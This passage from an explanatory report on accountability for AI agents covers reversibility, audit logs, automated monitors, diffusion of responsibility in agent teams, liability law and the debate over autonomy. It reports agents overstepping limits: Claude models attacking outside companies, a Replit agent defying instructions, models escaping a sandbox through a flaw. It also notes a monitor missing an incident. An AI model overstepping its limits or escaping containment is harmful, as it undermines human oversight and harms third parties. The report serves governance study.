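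The drug company MSD applies a similar limit to agents that come with other companies' software. IMDA reports that these agents can, by default, act only within that software, because the supplier may not have tested them across several systems.

An agent's mistakes don't last as long if its actions can be reversed. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer has to approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

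Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible. It can withdraw someone's access in seconds, but it can't take back files the person has already copied. An organisation that classes actions by reversibility should therefore ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the change in settings.

Logs help an organisation find out what an agent did, repair the damage and trace who was responsible. IMDA advises giving every agent its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user. CIANum wants users to be able to see which data, agents and outside services each task involved, and in what order.

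These records are useful only if someone examines them. Anthropic had transcripts of all four incidents, the earliest from January 2026. It started looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Its search of 141,006 test runs found three of the incidents but missed the January one, which staff found in August.

Automated monitoring can shorten the delay, depending on its design. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, the live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

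### When every agent keeps to its own task

Agents can also cause harm by staying strictly within their tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents. One job was to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

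The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating t of the 100 patients cost an average of

(4,000 × t + 500 × (100 − t)) / 100 = 500 + 35t dollars.

Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered 14 treatments, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the sepsis cases. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had both goals and had to choose which one to give up.

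Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another job, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model with a small gap on one job may therefore have a larger gap on another.

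The researchers used another model to search the transcripts for explanations. On the sepsis job, Mythos Preview teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. They also detected the untreated patients less often, and when they did, they were less likely to attempt a repair. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

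Across all models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and attempted repairs, the difference fell to about 4 points. They counted a run if any agent in it did these things, so teams of nine had more opportunities than single agents. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news job, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

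The gap did not reliably close when agents reviewed one another's work or when every programming agent was told it was responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager. On the sepsis job, it raised the average score by about 32 points over an ordinary team. With Opus 4.6 on the news job, it still left a gap of 8 points.

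The study used only Anthropic's models, and both programming jobs required a choice between safety and money. The teams that caught more sepsis cases also spent more, so the study shows which goal teams tend to sacrifice but doesn't show that their work is worse in every respect.

### Who may have to answer for the harm?

Responsibility can also be unclear because the people and companies behind an agent each control a different part of the system, and each part can fail.

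| Who | What they control | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and any approvals | Asks the agent to "clear out" a folder without saying what to keep |
| Deploying organisation | The task, permissions and supervision | Gives a refund agent access to payroll |
| Developer of the model or agent | Its behaviour and default safeguards | Lets an agent in a test area reach live data |
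| Tool provider | What the tool does and checks | Supplies a refund tool that pays twice when the agent calls it twice |

Replit built the agent, so it could fix the fault and, as SFist reports, offer Lemkin a refund. But a refund covers only the price of the service, which may be far less than the value of lost data. The companies that Claude attacked had not chosen to use the agent. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with the company that had built the tests, and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That commitment does not settle who would owe compensation.

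An agent can't be liable. The UK's ICO warns that organisations may try to blame agents for errors, but says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. CIANum agrees that an AI system has no legal personality, but considers such a system too autonomous to count as a passive tool.

The EU has no liability regime specifically for AI, having abandoned a proposed directive on the subject in 2025. The AI Act imposes duties on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems but does not establish who must compensate a victim. In France, as CIANum explains, a victim must rely on general law: liability for fault, liability for things in one's charge, contract, or the revised European rules on defective products.

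If the shop's agent sent a customer's refund to a stranger, the customer's simplest claim would probably be against the shop, under their contract. The shop might then claim against its software supplier, and would need logs to show where the error began. A company with no contract to rely on, like those in Anthropic's incidents, would probably have to argue that someone was at fault or was liable for a thing in their charge.

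Lawyers disagree about how much the AI Act's division of roles helps. CIANum expects it to make each company's part easier to identify. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the division fails when a company takes another's freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The model's provider did not create that combination, and Osmond and Jego find no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is responsible for its behaviour.

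### Binding law and official advice

Much of what public bodies have published about agents is advice, although it often restates duties from binding law. The ICO's January 2026 report is not formal guidance, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The Singapore government presents IMDA's framework as guidance in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

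| Source | Status | Position on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Binding | An identifiable organisation must answer for each use of personal data |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with full application due in 2027 as of July 2026 | Providers and deployers have duties, but the Act has no rules on compensation |
| CIANum and CNIL, July 2026 | Advice | Existing law applies; critical actions may need a person's approval |
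| ICO, January 2026 | Report, not formal guidance | Organisations remain responsible under existing data protection law |
| IMDA, version of June 2026 | Guidance | Deployers and the people overseeing agents remain accountable; contracts should divide duties with suppliers |

Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. An agent may contact several outside services during one task, which makes these roles harder to assign. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, asks controllers to map and document the data flows in its guidance, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*.

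The GDPR also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in a case about SCHUFA credit scores. CIANum interprets the judgment as requiring real human involvement that can influence the outcome. The case did not involve an agent, but the same reasoning could apply to one. If an agent rejects loan applications and a worker routinely approves its decisions without reading them, the lender may still be making fully automated decisions under the GDPR.

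In July 2026, European authorities were preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, which CIANum expected by the end of the year. The ICO is also updating its guidance on automated decisions.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

All these rules depend on people being able to keep an agent within limits. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents that can escape those limits. They describe increasing levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then selects tools, then controls the whole loop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

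People give up some control each time an agent is given more autonomy. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and these faults can compound as the model controls more steps. An agent free to write and run any code could also override the means of stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that systems with some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks than those with none.

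They reached this conclusion by reviewing research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and judging how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their definition leaves the scope of the proposal unclear. The top level covers any model that creates and runs new code, which would include ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a secure sandbox.

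Osmond and Jego's analysis suggests an objection to this paper, though they were not replying to it. They attribute the risk to the model's permissions, its tools and the code around it. In their example, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model with write access to a database has a great deal.

Suppose one agent follows a fixed script and makes a wrong payment in 1% of tasks, but can pay out up to $10,000 each time. Another plans its own steps and makes a wrong payment in 5% of tasks, but can pay out at most $100. The scripted agent's expected loss could be as high as $100 per task, while the more autonomous agent's could not exceed $5. If both had the $10,000 limit, the autonomous agent's expected loss could reach $500 per task, five times the scripted agent's maximum. An agent's permissions can therefore affect its risk more than its autonomy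 does.

An agent can act against its instructions, as Replit's did, so Osmond and Jego go too far when they describe an agent as strictly bound by its instructions and tools. An agent's behavior also depends on its underlying model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

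The case for a ban therefore depends largely on whether limits will hold as agents become more capable. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. But in the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, the models started in an isolated environment and broke out through a previously unknown flaw. A $100 cap in a payment tool may be enough to limit a refund agent, but an agent that can write and run its own code has many more ways to find a flaw in its sandbox.
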